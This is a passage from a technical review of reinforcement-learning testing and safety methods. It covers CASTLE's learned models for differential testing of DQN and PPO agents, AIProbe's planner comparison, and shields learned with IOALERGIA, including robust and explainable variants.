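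CASTLE fixes its clusters before it learns how the environment behaves, which is one weakness for larger tasks. Researchers who learn hybrid models have a similar problem, because they usually cut the recordings into segments first and then fit equations to each mode. In *One-Shot Learning in Hybrid System Identification*, Plambeck, Schmidt and colleagues argue that this often leads to inconsistencies because the two steps depend on each other, and they propose an iterative procedure instead.

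Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2026), in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning*, change the grouping while the agent learns. Their method is for large but finite sets of states. It divides the states into groups, and all states in a group must share the same probabilities of choosing each action. For a fixed grouping, they prove that the values computed for the groups differ from the true optimal values by at most

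(2ε + δ) / (1 − β).

The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there, and β is the discount factor. The quantity ε is half the largest difference in optimal value between two states in the same group. The quantity δ measures the loss over one step when the agent can't choose the best action for each state in a group separately. With ε = 0.02, δ = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the bound is 0.5.

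Grouping states can increase δ without adding to ε. For example, two cars could be equally close to success while one needs to accelerate left and the other right. Guan and colleagues detect such cases by estimating the value of each action for a group and for the smaller groups it could split into. If the estimates differ enough, their algorithm splits the group, and it merges groups again when the distinction no longer helps. They report much smaller representations and faster replanning than with standard methods that learn on all the states. CASTLE's k-means step, by contrast, groups states only by distance, so it would put the two cars together whenever their measurements were similar.

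## Using learned models to compare agents and to block unsafe actions

A policy computed from a CASTLE model can steer towards any cluster, not only the goal. In the 2024 conference version, Tappler and colleagues use this to compare two trained agents. The policy brings the environment into a chosen situation, and then one of the agents takes over. The testers compare how often the two agents fail from the same region of the environment. They call this differential testing, a term that in software engineering usually means giving two programs the same input and comparing their outputs.

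Comparing agents is useful because there is often no standard for how well an agent should do from a given situation. If an agent crashes in 30% of attempts, it may be a poor agent, or the situation may be nearly hopeless. If a second agent crashes in only 10% of attempts from the same situation, about two thirds of the first agent's crashes were avoidable.

### Choosing the clusters

Testing every cluster would take too long, so Muškardin ranks them by importance. The ranking needs an agent trained with an algorithm such as DQN, which learns a function Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and the worst action:

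I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a.

If the four actions in Lunar Lander have values of 210, 205, 190 and 60, the importance is 150, because one action is much worse than the others. If the values are 210, 208, 207 and 205, the importance is 5, and the agent's choice hardly matters.

The importance of a cluster is the sum of I(s) over all the states in it that the agent visited during 1,000 episodes. A cluster with 100 visits and an average importance of 20 scores 2,000, more than the 1,500 for a cluster with 10 visits and an average of 150. Situations that come up often therefore tend to rank higher, and the ranking can miss a rare situation in which a mistake would be disastrous. Muškardin tested the ten highest-ranked clusters in each task.

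### How a test run works

For each chosen cluster, CASTLE refines the model again with that cluster as the goal. This takes at most six rounds of 100 episodes, and fewer if the policy already reaches the cluster consistently. The testing then proceeds as follows:

1. The steering policy controls the environment until it enters the cluster. If the episode ends first, the run is inconclusive and counts for neither agent.
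2. One of the two agents takes over and acts until the episode ends.
3. The agent passes if it completes the task and fails otherwise. In Lunar Lander, a crash or a timeout is a failure. In Cartpole, the agent fails if it drops the pole or moves the cart too far to one side.

The agents take turns, with at most 8,000 runs per cluster. Muškardin left out Mountain Car and Acrobot because the only way to fail there is to run out of time.

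Steering is useful when testers can reset a simulator only to its normal starting states. If they could start the spacecraft in any state, they would not need a learned model to steer it there, but they would have to check that the state can occur in a real flight.

To decide whether two failure rates differ, Muškardin uses Fisher's exact test with a significance level of 0.05. The test gives the probability of a split of failures at least as unlikely as the observed one if both agents were equally likely to fail. If one agent fails 6 of 20 runs and the other 3 of 20, this probability is about 0.45, so chance could easily explain the difference. With the same rates over 100 runs each, 30 failures against 15, it falls to about 0.02, and the difference counts as significant. With 4,000 runs each and failure rates around 20%, a gap of two percentage points would be enough, so a significant difference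 can still be small.

### Similar rewards, different failure rates

The two Lunar Lander agents, one trained with DQN and the other with PPO, had almost equal average rewards of about 280 and 283. But their failure rates differed significantly in eight of the ten clusters, and PPO did worse in all eight. Muškardin used the model with automatic reduction, which was evidently good enough for steering even though its own policy landed in only 35% of episodes.

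Both Cartpole agents had a perfect score of 200 ± 0, but their failure rates differed significantly in six of the ten clusters. DQN had the higher rate in all six.

An average reward can hide such differences because it depends mostly on what happens often. Suppose a situation comes up in 1% of ordinary episodes, and from there one agent fails 30% of the time and the other 10%. These failures then occur in 0.3% of the first agent's episodes and 0.1% of the second's. Even for the worse agent, 100 ordinary episodes have a 74% chance of containing no such failure. Differential testing instead collects hundreds or thousands of attempts from that one situation.

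The Cartpole result also shows that a single cluster can cover quite different states. Muškardin checked that each agent reaches the tested clusters by itself. An agent with a perfect score must pass through them without dropping the pole, yet agents failed when the steering policy brought them there. The steering policy must therefore enter the clusters in states that the agents rarely or never reach on their own, for example with the pole falling faster. So the test measures how well an agent recovers from unfamiliar states more than how well it performs in normal use. This is useful for assessing a system that may be disturbed from outside, but an agent with a higher failure rate here is not necessarily riskier in ordinary operation.

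### How reliable the comparison is

The importance ranking of clusters is based on the visits and value estimates of DQN, one of the two agents being compared. This might help DQN, which has had practice in the states it visits often, or hurt it. Muškardin replies that DQN did better in one task and worse in the other. This makes a strong bias in one direction unlikely, but two tasks are too few to rule out that the choice of clusters affected both results. Repeating the comparison with clusters chosen from the states that PPO visits would show whether the results hold.

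Test situations can also come from a search. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler and others search for a sequence of actions that solves the task, and treat the states where the search backtracks as safety-critical "boundary states". They then test, in the video game Super Mario Bros., how well an agent escapes danger near those states. Muškardin does not compare CASTLE's tests with other ways of testing agents, so there is no evidence yet on which method finds differences with fewer runs.

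The program in Muškardin's pseudocode applies Fisher's test after every run and stops at the first significant result, which gives it repeated chances of a false alarm. A significance level of 0.05 limits false alarms to 5% only if the program tests once, after a number of runs fixed in advance. Applying a standard test at this level ten times, at even intervals, raises the probability of a false alarm to about 19%, and applying it a hundred times raises it to about 37%. Fisher's test is stricter than its stated level when the counts are small, which reduces the problem somewhat, but 8,000 runs allow thousands of tests. Muškardin mentions no correction for repeated testing, or for testing ten clusters at once. Stopping early also tends to catch a difference when it happens to look large, so the measured differences may be too big.

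I think the overall finding survives this.

If the agents were equally good in every cluster, a false alarm would be equally likely to favor either agent. Even if all eight Lunar Lander differences were false alarms, the chance that they all favored the same agent would be 1 in 128. For the six in Cartpole, it would be 1 in 32. The agents therefore very probably differ, but the result for any single cluster is less certain than the 0.05 level suggests.

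### Agent errors and impossible tasks

When both agents often fail from a cluster, comparing them can't show whether they share a weakness or whether no agent could have succeeded. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with AIProbe, a tool that compares an agent with a search-based planner instead of a second agent.

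AIProbe generates many versions of an environment, and many tasks within each, by spreading its samples evenly over the range of every adjustable setting. The planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal safely, trying different sequences in the simulator. If the planner succeeds and the agent fails, AIProbe reports an agent error. If the planner finds no solution, AIProbe attributes the failure to the environment.

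Separating infeasible tasks from the agent's own failures matters most in a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava. Of 10,000 generated tasks, an average of 6,815 were infeasible. The standard agent failed all of these and no others, so its raw failure rate of 68% would have wrongly suggested that it performed badly. An agent whose model left out the lava failed about 2,138 of the 3,185 feasible tasks.

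The planner's results are less certain in larger environments, where a search may run out of time without showing that a task is impossible. Mehta and colleagues also define their environments as deterministic. In a random environment, a plan may succeed once by luck, so an agent that fails at the same task has not necessarily made a mistake. In CASTLE's tests, a similar planner could start from the exact state in which the agent takes over, to check whether the agent could have avoided failing.

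### Shields learned from experience

A model that predicts failures can also be used to build a shield, which removes actions judged too risky before the agent chooses. Computing a shield normally requires a model of everything in the environment that affects safety, and often no such model is available. The method in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger, Könighofer, Muškardin and colleagues, 2022) learns one with IOALERGIA while the agent trains. This work predates CASTLE and doesn't use it.

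For every state s of the learned model and every action a, a model checker computes val(s, a), the highest probability of staying safe for the next h steps if the agent starts with a. The shield blocks the action if

val(s, a) < λ · (the highest val of any action in s).

Tappler, Pranger and colleagues used λ = 0.95 and h = 2. If the best action keeps the agent safe with probability 0.98, the minimum allowed probability is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, so the shield allows an action that is safe with probability 0.95 and blocks one that is safe with probability 0.90.

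Because the limit is relative, the shield always allows at least one action, even in a bad position. If the best action has only a 0.50 chance of staying safe, the shield also allows one with 0.48. The rule also lets an agent keep choosing actions with a 5% risk when a safe one exists, but after 20 such actions its chance of having avoided an accident is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A shield with a horizon of two steps doesn't react to a trap three steps away.

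Training starts with a shield that allows every action. After every 1,000 episodes, IOALERGIA learns a new model from all the traces so far, and a new shield replaces the old one. In the model used during training, an action that the agent has never tried in a state leaves that state unchanged, so that the agent can explore. For the final shield, Tappler et al. propose treating untried actions as unsafe instead.

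The agent has to have some accidents before the model can predict them. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues state that they "cannot enforce absolute safety".

### Results in 24 gridworlds

They tested the method in gridworlds, where an agent moves from tile to tile towards a goal. Some tiles are pits, which end the episode, and others are slippery, so the agent may slide in an unintended direction. They used three layouts, each in eight sizes. Every experiment ran for 30,000 episodes and was repeated 30 times, with and without a shield.

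In the zigzag layout, the direct route crosses slippery tiles beside pits. The shield made almost no difference in the three smallest worlds, but shielded agents did better on average from the fourth size up. In the fourth world, they began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, while unshielded agents needed about twice as many. In the two largest worlds, unshielded agents did not reach the goal consistently by the end of training.

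The results were similar in the walls layout, where walls and pits block the shortest paths. In the largest of these worlds, the shielded agents reached the goal consistently in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, while the unshielded agents had still not done so after 30,000. In the slippery-shortcut layout, the shield had hardly any effect at any size.

Tappler, Pranger and colleagues suggest that the pits in the slippery-shortcut worlds are farther from the best paths, so agents find safe routes without help. In the other layouts, an unshielded agent may keep falling into pits before it reaches the goal and its reward. A shield can prevent some of those falls and so speed up learning.

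They also found that, in the walls worlds, the shield helped when the learned model had fewer states than the world had tiles, and helped more as the difference grew. With a small model, what the agent learned beside one pit can carry over to every similar pit. But the larger worlds also have longer routes, which make the task harder without a shield, and the experiments do not show which of these explains the shield's larger benefit.

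The gains were less reliable in the zigzag layout. Results varied more between repetitions with a shield than without one, and in the largest world the number of accidents still varied widely at the end of training. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues think some of the learned models may have missed information relevant to safety.

### What a CASTLE shield would need

These shields worked in discrete worlds and relied on a safety abstraction that people had supplied. For each tile, the learner received the terrain type and the directions of any neighbouring pits. CASTLE forms its clusters by distance alone, so a cluster could include both situations where a spacecraft can still brake and situations where it can't.

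The CASTLE preprint and Muškardin's thesis both list shielding as future work, and there appears to be no published demonstration since. The gridworld shield follows a single state of the model, but a CASTLE shield would have to handle a belief spread over several states, and an action may be safe in one and dangerous in another. A cautious shield could block any action that is too risky in at least one of these states, but it would also block many harmless actions. The same risk estimates could support runtime monitoring, in which the system only raises an alarm and leaves the choice to the agent or a human operator.

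Another difficulty is that IOALERGIA gives each transition a single estimated probability. If the agent took an action only a few times and had no accident, the estimated risk is 0, however large the true risk is. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each estimate with a confidence interval and compute the shield for the worst case within these intervals. They prove that the shield then meets the required safety level with high confidence. In their experiments, shields built from single estimates often missed that level when there were few samples. The robust shields met it, but agents using them earned lower rewards at first. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

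However, intervals would not fully solve CASTLE's problem, because the proof assumes a finite safety abstraction whose true transition probabilities lie within the intervals. If a CASTLE cluster mixes slow and fast cars, more data would narrow the interval, but possibly around a probability that is wrong for both kinds of car.

Muškardin also proposes using the models for explanation and policy repair, which means correcting a trained agent's faulty choices. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues repair policies using fuzz testing, which automatically generates many varied runs.

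*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, including Könighofer, shows how decision trees could make a shield readable. The first tree sorts states into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. The second shows which actions the shield allows in the current kind of state, and the third lists likely ways in which a blocked action could lead to an accident. In a simulation of a three-lane highway, the shield was a table with 232,216 entries, while the first tree had 57 nodes and the second had about 45 on average.

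Their method still takes an MDP of the environment as given, so it doesn't show that a learned model would be good enough. The trees are readable because they use quantities such as the distance to the next car. Someone would have to translate CASTLE's numbered clusters back into terms people understand before such a tree could explain a CASTLE shield.
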